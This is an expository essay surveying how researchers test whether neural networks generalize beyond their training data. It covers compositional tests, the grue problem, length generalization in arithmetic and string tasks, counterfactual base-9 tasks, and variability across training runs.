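An input can also look new but require a computation the network was trained on. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. They then tested sequences absent from training. Many such sequences do the same thing as a training sequence. For example, picking out the vowels and finding the most frequent letter give the same result in either order if that letter is a vowel. When Pruthi and colleagues put each group of equivalent sequences entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers fell to near zero. They conclude that a test sequence should count as new only if it computes a new function from input to output. This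 standard is stricter than requiring a new combination of symbols, and it applies to whole operations, whereas Chang and colleagues compare parts of an input.

Any such calculation also depends on which differences between inputs the researcher ignores. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) calculates how much of COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas, the training data cover. For seven types of test sentence that put a phrase in a new grammatical position, coverage rises from zero to almost 100% when different positions are treated as interchangeable. Ignoring enough differences would make nearly any test look familiar, so the paper warns against choosing which ones to ignore just to get the highest coverage.

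### Features that neither rule uses

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about the color of emeralds in 2031. The usual reply is that "green" is simpler. Goodman answered that "green" would be the complicated word for people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green), because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

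In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) assume that inputs come divided into features, and they prefer rules that use few of them. In their version of the grue problem, an object has two features, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "green if e = 1" uses only e. The grue rule uses both features because it gives the same answers before 2030 and the opposite ones afterwards.

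Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Suppose the target function uses at most k of the n features, and a learner finds a rule that also uses at most k and fits every training example. With enough examples, the rule will very probably be right on almost all inputs from the training distribution, and on almost all inputs from any test distribution that matches it on the features that the rule or the target function uses. The other features may change in any way.

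In symbols, let f be the target and h the learner's rule. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the test distribution, and let A be the set of features that f or h uses. For some constant C, if the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h that fits the training examples satisfies

P( h(x) = f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D′,

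for every D′ that agrees with D on A. Here d measures how flexible the rules on k features are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which those rules can give every possible combination of answers. (This is called the VC dimension.) The term k log n is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter.

The proof uses a standard theorem, which shows that with this many examples, any h that fits them disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D. Whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features in A, so if those features have the same joint distribution in the test, h and f disagree there as often as on inputs from D.

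An example shows why A has to include the features of both rules. Suppose the target is f = x1 and the learner arrives at h = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. In training, x2 is always 0.

| x1 | x2 | Target f | Learner's rule h | Occurs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Test |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Test |

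The learner is right on every training input. If x2 is always 1 in the test, the learner is wrong on every test input, even though x1, the only feature the target depends on, has the same distribution as in training. A learner that used only x1 would have been right on every input.

This suggests that untrained inputs should still count if they differ from the training inputs in features that neither the target nor the learner's rule uses. For example, suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If it ignores that pixel, we can expect it to cope with a photograph where the pixel is yellow.

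As a standard of fairness, though, this would excuse a learner that uses x2 from the test that exposes its mistake, because whether a test is admissible depends on what the learner has learned. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that test, but that doesn't make the test unfair. To find out whether a network has learned f, a tester would do better to keep fixed only the features that f uses and vary the rest, since a network that fails has then relied on something irrelevant.

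The result also depends on the choice of features, as one would expect from Goodman's reply. If someone describes the same inputs by x2 and y, where y = x1 XOR x2, the learner's rule is just y and the target becomes y XOR x2, so the wrong rule is now the simpler one. Aaronson and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem in which a rule may depend on a few weighted sums of features instead of a few single features, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change the result. This version doesn't remove the difficulty here, because XOR is not a weighted sum.

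Aaronson and colleagues trained simple models on census data from Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texans. Accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% when the models used about 100 of the 711 available columns and fell to 77.3% when they used about 700. Accuracy on randomly held-out Californians stayed near 87.6% throughout, so testing on them alone would not have revealed the drop.

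### What each proposal would admit

If we use these ideas as standards for choosing test inputs, which not all their authors intended, they disagree even about the running example.

| Standard | Untrained inputs that count | Random held-out pairs, modulo 113 | A removed square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Drawn in the same way as the training inputs | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Without close neighbours in training | Mostly no | Yes, away from the edges |
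| Chang and colleagues | Outside the k-coverage | Yes | Yes |
| Aaronson and colleagues | Matching training on the features that either rule uses | Yes | No |

The answer for the square in the last row is "no" because addition uses both numbers. Each number still occurs in training, but the combinations in the square don't, and the theorem requires the joint distribution to match. A weaker version allows some mismatch if there are more examples, but it also fails when none of the test combinations could have appeared in training.

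The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Aaronson and colleagues describe tests that a learner can be expected to pass, while Hu and colleagues want tests that a learner can't pass by relying on nearby cases. A good test should rule out some simpler explanation named in advance, such as interpolation or swapping, and the training data should still be enough for a learner to succeed. The square meets both conditions for modular addition, because OLMo failed on it and FANformer, with the same pairs removed, largely filled it in. In the random tables of Chang and colleagues, inputs outside the k-coverage meet only the first condition, because nothing in the training data could have supplied the answers.

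## Longer inputs and changed rules as tests

The school method of addition applies the same steps to every column, so a person who learned it on three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers. A learner who can add only the shorter numbers has apparently learned something other than that method. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for success on inputs longer than any in training, and many regard it as the real test of whether a network has learned an algorithm.

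### Whether addition has to work at any length

In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) argues that if a rule has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a network hasn't learned the rule at all, just as a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally answer 5 to 2 + 2. In Wei's view, such a network has learned a pattern that matches the rule in the training range.

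Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, give a less demanding reason for caring about length, similar to Choi's argument about infinitely many questions. A network of fixed size cannot store a table for every length, so a network that answers correctly at every length must reflect the structure of the task.

The trouble with Wei's standard is that every physical device is finite and makes errors. A person who gets each column right 99.9% of the time will get 98.4% of 16-column sums right, but only 37% of 1,000-column sums. It seems more natural to say that this person knows how to add but sometimes makes mistakes than to say that they never learned.

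Some networks can't take in inputs longer than those they were trained on. A transformer reads all its symbols at once and needs an added signal, called a position encoding, to mark each symbol's place. If it learns a separate signal for each of 40 positions during training, it has none for the 41st. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes such encodings as undefined beyond the training length. We still say that an eight-digit pocket calculator adds, though it has the same kind of limit.

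So how a network fails matters. A network that has learned the algorithm could still make small errors that accumulate as inputs get longer, but a sudden collapse in accuracy just past the length of the longest training example is much harder to explain that way.

### Tests up to length 500

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks involving strings of symbols. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A network's score was the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test strings. Delétang and colleagues reported each architecture's best run on a task, because they wanted to know whether the architecture could learn the task at all, and counted a score of at least 90% as a pass.

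The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they need. The simplest tasks, such as parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), need only a fixed number of internal states. Reversing a string needs a stack, which stores symbols but gives access only to the top one. Binary addition needs a tape on which every cell is accessible. The table gives percentage scores for these three tasks, on which guessing scores 50%.

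| Architecture | Tasks passed (of 15) | Parity | Reversing a string | Binary addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (reads one symbol at a time) | 4 | 100 | 62.0 | 50.3 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with better memory) | 5 | 100 | 60.9 | 55.5 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 7 | 100 | 100 | 52.7 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 2 | 52.0 | 62.3 | 54.3 |

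The transformer also scored only 24.2% on simple modular arithmetic, where guessing gives 20%. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the position encodings were causing the failure. Inside one transformer, the activity for strings of 50 symbols looked much like the activity for strings of 40, but the activity for strings of 150 was completely different. The modular-addition network is also a transformer, but its input always contains exactly two numbers.

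They concede that any maximum test length makes the task finite, but they regard success at such lengths as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm. The 90% pass mark is too lenient to support that conclusion. A network that gets each symbol right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get a whole 100-symbol answer right about three times in 100,000. The tape network's score of 100% on addition is much better evidence.

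### What position encodings and formats change

Four years later, plain transformers still failed the addition test. Altabaa and colleagues trained them on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, in 27 configurations that combined three model sizes with nine position encodings. To pass, a single trained network had to score at least 90% at every tested size, after a correction for guessing. For addition, the whole answer had to be right.

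Networks generalized well on some tasks, such as deciding whether most of the digits in a string are 1s, but not on binary addition. None of the position encodings worked on every task. For example, only networks without any position encoding could judge deeply nested brackets at length 256, and they succeeded in just one of five training runs.

On parity, the networks didn't fit their training data. Trained on 65,536 examples of only eight digits each, they got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of those examples right. Because the training failed, we can infer little from this result about whether the networks would have extended a rule they had learned.

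*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses why two common position encodings fail on longer numbers. Rotary encoding, which most current language models use, represents the distance between two symbols as an angle, and longer numbers produce distances that never came up in training. ALiBi weakens the influence of distant symbols, which makes sums harder because a carry can travel from the units column to the front of the number, as in 999 + 1.

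Writing the answer backwards helps with carries because the model can then work out each carry before using it. According to *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models with about 10 million parameters have mastered addition and subtraction with this format and some training on ordinary text. The paper describes handling numbers longer than those in training as still an open challenge.

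A more direct remedy is position coupling, which gives the same position label to digits that belong together, such as the units digits of two numbers. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that it leads to significant length generalization on parity, addition and multiplication, especially when the model also writes out intermediate steps. Multiplication remains harder. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) found that models that didn't write out steps failed on longer products, mainly because of the middle digits, which are the most sensitive to changes in the input.

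*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that length generalization improved with longer training for both addition and multiplication. As with grokking, a model may therefore fail on longer inputs because researchers stopped training it too early.

The most impressive results come from networks with the repetition built in. Wei built a network that applies one small rule at every position, using only neighbouring positions, and repeats this until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit sums, it was 100% accurate on sums of a million digits. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a network to sort lists of 16 items, and it then sorted lists of 64 and 128 without error. Without extra training signals about which stage of the procedure it had reached, the network failed even on lists of 16.

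Wei's network learned how to add a column, but Wei supplied the instruction to do the same in every column. The finished network does add million-digit numbers correctly, but it did not learn the whole procedure from its training data.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also found that a standard network trained to imitate insertion sort, which moves items into place one at a time, used a different procedure. When they decoded its internal state at each step, half of 64 test lists were already sorted by step 4, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. Testing a network on longer lists can show whether it sorts correctly, but not whether it uses insertion sort.

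### A longer record is still a finite record

Barman and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can establish that a network has learned a rule. They compare the training data to the past sums in Kripke's quus puzzle. A test on longer numbers only adds more sums, and infinitely many rules still fit all of them but give different answers to the sums not yet tested.

Barman and colleagues consider a reply to the sceptic from the theory of learning in the limit. Suppose a learner must decide whether every number in an endless sequence is positive. It can assume that they all are and change its answer at the first negative one, so it reaches the right answer after at most one revision. They object that the reply assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which is what the sceptic questions.

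In their first experiments, they trained several language models to add numbers with up to a set number of digits, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. "Plain" means ordinary text. The column decoder lines up the digits of the two numbers and produces the answer starting with the units. "Number features" adds a numerical description of each number to the text, and the Abacus method labels each digit by its column.

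| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Within the range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Plain | 30.18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
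| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

Errors accumulating over more columns can't explain these falls in accuracy. Lucie-7B got 98.6% of sums right within its range. If we assume that a typical sum there had 15 columns and that errors occurred independently in each column, it got about 99.9% of columns right. At that rate, it should have got about 97% of 32-digit sums right, but it got only 13.6% of sums with 31 or 32 digits right.

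Better internal information about the numbers wasn't enough for the model to add longer numbers either. In the plain Llama model, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the internal activity only 12.7% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding number features raised this to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy three or four digits past the training range was still only 0.10%.

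The second experiment tested whether models can extract a general formula from a word problem and reuse it. Barman and colleagues took 214 school-level problems and wrote a partner for each, with the same structure but a new setting and new numbers. In one problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Both follow the formula (a − b − c) × d.

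Each of ten models had to solve the second problem directly, write the formula for the first, and apply its own formula to the numbers of the second. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when solving directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but differed much more when applying their own formulas (86.9% and 72.0%).

Barman and colleagues then raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits. Accuracy in applying the formula fell to 43.5% for Qwen3-32B, 30.4% for Qwen3-8B and 2.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 59.3% on the original numbers. OLMo-2-32B got none right, although about 78% of its formulas were correct.

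These drops probably reflect difficulty with arithmetic more than difficulty with abstraction. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition, but it got the right answer from 181 of them with the original numbers and from only 90 with the large ones. When Barman and colleagues gave it the large numbers already matched to their variables and asked it to solve the problem directly, it still scored only 45.3%. The models also had to answer briefly, and the Qwen models ran without their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

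In a third experiment, the models received the addition rule and instructions to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on 5-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums, only 24 came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps led to 100000 but it gave the correct answer, 96460, so it must have got that answer some other way.

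This is weak evidence about the strongest current models, which normally reason at length before answering. Altabaa and colleagues found that GPT-5, since superseded, solved most of their tasks up to size 128 when reasoning was switched on. Binary addition was one of the exceptions.

### Whether the argument counts against every test equally

The finite-record argument applies equally to every test that leaves some cases untried. That includes the tests Barman and colleagues propose, since 214 pairs of word problems and sums of 35 digits are also finite records, so the argument gives no reason to prefer testing abstraction or recursion over testing held-out sums. Any advantage of testing abstraction or recursion has to come from what the tests reveal, such as the gap between the two Qwen models.

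The argument also doesn't predict the collapse in addition, although Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem does. Kripke's sceptic asks what justifies the answer 125, and would ask the same of a network that had been right at every length. The collapse has more ordinary causes, including position encodings. Labelling digits by column raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from zero to 34% on numbers three or four digits past its range.

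An exhaustive test, such as running the modular-addition network on every pair, escapes the argument, except for the question of who chose the target.

Tests differ in which rival explanations they rule out. Held-out sums of up to 30 digits can't distinguish a network that adds from one that adds only up to 30 digits, but a 31-digit sum can. The second possibility is much more plausible than quus, because the network wasn't trained on a 31st digit, which gives us a reason to expect it to fail there. If a network passes at every length up to 500, someone who expects it to fail at 501 needs a reason, such as a limit on its memory. Tests just past the training range are therefore far more useful than the same number of extra tests within it, though neither kind proves the general claim.

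### Arithmetic in base 9

Besides testing a model on longer sums, researchers can keep the input small and change the rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and altered the usual conditions of each. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while a model with habits specific to the usual version should do worse on the altered one.

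They tested early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. To check that a model had understood the new condition, they also asked it an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's scores in percent. Its prompts included an instruction to think step by step on every task except writing programs. Where a task was altered in several ways, the table gives the range of scores.

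| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing a program | The same | 87.4 | 68.2 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76 | 66–70 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
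| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions swapped or rotated | 98 | 9–71 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down or rotated | 86 | 47–52 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Five other tunings | 42.5 | 10–25.8 |
| Naming a note in a well-known tune | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
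| Completing a trio in the card game SET | The rule for one feature reversed | 100 | 61 |

GPT-4 got the easier base-9 question right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the instruction explains little of its drop in addition accuracy. The other models did far worse than GPT-4, getting at most 10% of the base-9 sums right with the same prompt. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that GPT-4 relied on familiarity with particular bases, since a general method should work equally well in all of them.

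Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. On most tasks, models scored above chance on the altered version, and those that did better on the usual version generally did better on the altered one too. Worked examples also narrowed the gap between the two versions. With 16 of them in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10.

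These scores come from models that are several generations old, so we can't use them to judge how well current systems handle altered rules. Researchers also still disagree about what such a test measures.

### The same procedure or a new one

To add 27 + 35 in base 10, we add the units to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, and get 62. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and twelve is one nine and three units, so we write 3 and carry 1, and get 63. The method of adding column by column and carrying is the same, but 36 of the 81 single-digit sums that a base-9 adder needs are written differently in base 10. Someone who has memorized the base-10 sums has to relearn those 36 or convert between bases.

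So whether base 9 tests the same procedure depends on how much detail we use to describe the procedure, as with Seiller's two versions of Euclid's method. If the learner's procedure takes the base as an input, base 9 is another case of it, but if the number 10 is built in, base 9 requires a different procedure. A pocket calculator would get 27 + 35 wrong in base 9, but that wouldn't show that it can't add.

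Wu and colleagues acknowledge that altered versions may be harder for other reasons. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall the tune in the familiar key and then shift it, which adds a step. People might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when they have little time, but Wu and colleagues suggest that they would still have what linguists call competence, the underlying ability.

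A similar dispute arose in 2024 over letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell set these puzzles in shuffled alphabets. People still did well, but GPT models did noticeably worse than with the ordinary alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people have. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires a separate skill, counting places along an unfamiliar list. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting did about as well as people.

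The reply shows that a low score on an altered task doesn't by itself reveal which part of the procedure is missing. The score is still some evidence against the model, because any person or program that solves the puzzle has to do the counting somehow. Testing the counting alone would help separate the two explanations.

### Which inputs belong to the original task

Ordinary addition is defined for whole numbers of any length, so a network that fails at 31 digits has not learned it. The network may still have learned addition for numbers of up to 30 digits. If that was the claim, the failure doesn't count against the claim, because 31-digit numbers are outside its domain.

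Base 9 is different because it changes the right answer to the same written problem. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. A function can't give both answers for the same input, so either the base is part of the input or there are two target functions. When a user tells a language model which base to use, the base is part of the input. A failure in base 9 then counts against the claim that the model can add in any base, but not against the claim that it can add in base 10.

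Wu and colleagues' other tasks also divide into those that keep the rules and those that change them. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, so logic also covers arguments with absurd premises, and GPT-4's fall from 98.8% to 82.7% counts against its logic. The altered chess openings change only the starting position, so they test the same rules of movement. The SET task reverses one of the game's rules, so it tests a different game.

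Neither kind of test is possible for the modular-addition network, because its input is always two symbols from a fixed list and nothing in it can indicate a change of rule.

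## What a network's internals settle about inputs nobody has tested

Networks with the same architecture, the same training data and similar test scores can give very different answers to inputs outside the test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

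McCoy and colleagues then tested sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. The best network got 66.2% of these pairs right and the worst got 0%, while guessing would get 50%.

The weights reflect the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the same 100 networks by their weights. That work put two networks in the same group if a path connected their weights without passing through weights that perform badly on the original task. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the networks by their accuracy on misleading sentences of this kind.

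### Addition from different starting points

The same thing happens with addition. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, with the numbers written backwards and each digit labelled to mark its column. Ten networks received the same examples in the same order but started from different random weights. All ten were perfect on sums up to that length, but on 100-digit sums the best got more than 98% right and two got almost none right.

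Without those two, over 90% of the wrong answers on 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. This looks more like a general procedure with occasional slips than the lack of one. Accuracy on long sums also depended on the order of the training examples, and it rose and fell during training while accuracy on shorter sums stayed near perfect. Networks with ten times as many weights varied about as much.

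Later studies found similar variation. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do related tasks with up to 32 digits. Five runs on the same dataset differed considerably in how well they added numbers of 17 to 32 digits. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) tested seven recurrent networks, each saved at the point where it did best on held-out inputs of length 40. Their accuracy at length 80 averaged 74.9%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Variation can also be small because all the runs fail, as in one version of the network, where the standard deviation fell from 17 points at length 160 to 3 at length 320 and accuracy at the longer length was close to chance.

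*PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty language models trained from scratch and finds that benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of the same size, with two exceptions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with McCoy and colleagues' results, because the benchmarks were ordinary ones, and McCoy and colleagues' networks also agreed closely on an ordinary test.

The ten adding networks had the same architecture, data and training settings, and were tested on the same long sums, so none of these can explain why their scores differed. How well a network handles long sums therefore depends on the individual trained network, and can't be inferred from its score on short sums. Any claim that a type of transformer learns to add 100-digit numbers should include how many of the training runs succeeded.

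Since nobody can test sums of every length, a claim about all of them has to rest on how the network works.

### What short examples can fix

He and Wu argue that it depends on what kind of information a learner uses. They call everything that determines the learner's next step its *situation*. A quantity in the situation is a *coordinate* if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as a position or a running count does. A quantity that records only whether two things match is a *coincidence*, since its only possible values are yes and no, however long the input is.

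One way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position number and look the symbols up by number. If the training strings had at most 40 symbols, position 41 is new, and the examples don't determine how to handle it.

The other uses a counter, which it moves up by one for each symbol that comes in and down by one for each symbol that goes out. Given 1 0 0, it records 1 when the counter is at 1, 0 at 2 and 0 at 3. It then retrieves the symbols it recorded at 3, 2 and 1, which gives 0 0 1. The counter reaches larger values on longer strings, but the procedure uses only the match between the current value and an earlier one. Its situation at each step consists of whether it is taking in or giving out symbols, the symbol coming in, and the symbol it has retrieved. He and Wu count eight such situations, all of which occur on strings of at most two symbols, so a string of 500 symbols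 produces no new ones.

Their first theorem has two parts. The first is that if a learner's answers can depend on a coordinate, then for every training length N the learner has a twin that acts identically in every situation that inputs of up to N symbols produce, but answers differently on some longer input. The twin is the same learner with its answer changed only where the coordinate has a value that never came up in training.

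The second part concerns learners that use only coincidences, the present symbol, a finite set of internal states and a finite set of records. For any task there is a length, N_teach, such that every learner of this kind that is right on all inputs up to N_teach is right on every input its memory can hold. The proof is short:

1. Finitely many situations and actions allow only finitely many rules. With eight situations and four possible actions in each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536.
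2. Every rule that is wrong somewhere has a shortest input on which it is wrong.
3. Let N_teach be the longest of these shortest failures.
4. A rule that is right on every input up to N_teach can't be one of the wrong rules.

According to the first part, if training could have produced the twin, the training data don't determine whether a network with access to a coordinate will fail. The network's weights may still determine this, because a network can ignore a coordinate it receives.

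### A machine that reverses a million symbols

He and Wu built a machine with the kind of memory their theorem requires. Its counters, which they call clocks, are sets of small cycles. If a clock has cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps that turn together, it returns to its starting position after 2,310 steps, the product of the five numbers. A trained recurrent network, the controller, moves the clocks and receives the records they retrieve, but it never receives the clocks' readings.

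They trained this machine on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, three times each, with strings of up to 40 symbols. The table shows how many runs were at least 99% accurate near the end of the training range, and how many of those also averaged at least 99% at lengths 41 to 500.

| Learner | Runs that fitted the training range | Runs that also succeeded on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| He and Wu's machine | 30 | 27 |
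| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 19 | 0 |

The comparison is uneven because He and Wu supplied the machine's memory, so training only had to find the rule for using it. Delétang and colleagues' networks with a tape also succeeded on several of these tasks. But He and Wu's controller found its procedures from inputs and answers alone. In every machine that learned reversal, a clock moved forward during the input and backward during the answer.

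The controller never receives the clocks' readings, so He and Wu could replace the clocks after training. With larger clocks, machines trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed strings of a million symbols without error.

The theory also predicts how a machine fails when the string is too long for its memory. Suppose the clock repeats after L steps and the string has n symbols, with n greater than L. The first L answers are right. Each of the remaining n − L answers retrieves a symbol from the wrong place, because a later symbol has the same clock reading. With random binary digits, the wrong symbol is right half the time, so

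accuracy = ( L + ½(n − L) ) / n.

For n = 500, the formula predicts 56% accuracy when L = 60 and 71% when L = 210. Measured accuracy differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average. Predictions of a trained network's accuracy on untested inputs are rarely this exact, and this one was possible because He and Wu designed the part that fails.

In another experiment, He and Wu used short inputs to predict failure on longer ones. They retrained some controllers with the current step number as an additional input. Then, on strings of 31 to 40 symbols, they shifted the step numbers to values that belong to much longer strings. On reversal and two other tasks, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and the same networks had perfect accuracy at length 500. On evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 5, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 was only 29%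 to 67%. All these networks had fitted the training range. The shift exposed the ones that depended on the step number, although it did so by feeding them values from outside that range.

### Spare capacity

The theorem guarantees much less for a large controller than the reversal example suggests. He and Wu prove that if a correct procedure needs k internal states, a controller with (m + 2)k states can follow it on every input up to length m and fail at length m + 1. The controller uses its extra states to count the symbols. N_teach therefore grows with the number of extra states.

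The trained controller has 256 units. If each unit took only two values, there could be up to 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, combinations. The theorem alone can't explain why 40 symbols, let alone five, were enough for such a network. Part of the explanation must be that training tends to produce some rules rather than others.

Binary addition shows how spare capacity can let a machine learn the wrong rule. He and Wu's handwritten procedure for addition encounters every situation it can face on inputs of length 9 or less. Yet machines trained on inputs of up to ten symbols learned a rule that matched addition on those sums but not on longer ones. When training went up to twenty symbols, the errors almost disappeared, and the machines got between 99.2% and 100% of sums of two 100-bit numbers exactly right. Training up to length 9 would have been enough only for a learner that copied the procedure's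 internal moves and records as well as its answers.

The guarantee also requires the learner to be right on every input up to N_teach, whereas a test usually checks only a sample. It requires exact matches too. When He and Wu let the machine average over nearby clock readings, every run still fitted the training range, but accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that need memory of the past.

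### Whether this answers Kripke

He and Wu say that a disposition based only on coincidences settles the question in favor of plus over quus. This is a good reply to the finitude problem, at least for their machine. The enlarged machine is well defined, unlike the enlarged brain in Kripke's objection, because its memory can grow while its controller stays the same. He and Wu also built it.

The theorem doesn't determine which function the learner should compute. Consider a target that reverses strings of up to 1,000 symbols and gives all zeros for longer ones. A machine that always reverses matches this target on every string up to length 1,000 and then fails, so N_teach for this target is more than 1,000. For ordinary reversal with a small controller, it could be far less. The length that guarantees success therefore depends on the target, and the sceptic says the examples don't determine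 the target. Someone who has seen only short strings would need to assume that the target is itself a rule of the simple kind. With that assumption, enough examples determine the answer at every length.

The error problem remains too, since the machines trained on ten-symbol sums count as wrong only because He and Wu had chosen addition.

### How long the training examples must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, looked for a formula for the required length. Their idealized learner receives the right answer for every string of up to N symbols and picks the simplest rule that fits them all. If the target is a finite automaton with c states, N = 2c − 2 is always enough.

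Parity needs two states, odd and even, so the seven strings of up to two symbols, counting the empty string, are enough to single it out as the simplest rule. Checking a written sum column by column from the units needs three states (no carry, a carry, and an error found), so all right and wrong sums of up to four columns are enough to single out addition. Zhou and colleagues' networks trained on sums ten times as long, and some still failed at 100 digits. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers didn't even fit their eight-digit parity examples. The formula describes how much data would be enough for an ideal learner, but real training can do much worse.

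Other kinds of target need longer examples:

| Kind of target | Length of examples that is enough |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton with c states | 2c − 2 |
| One-layer C-RASP program with constants up to T | Grows at most as T² |
| Transformer with fixed numerical precision | Exponential in the size of its description |
| C-RASP programs with two or more layers | No computable bound |
| Context-free grammar (rules for nested phrases) | No computable bound |

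C-RASP is a small programming language that closely matches what transformers can compute. Its programs count symbols and compare the counts, for example to decide whether a string has more a's than b's.

"No computable bound" means that some finite length is enough for each target, but no program can work out a safe length from the target's size. No program can decide in general whether two context-free grammars define the same language. If a program could compute a safe length, it could decide this by checking all strings up to that length.

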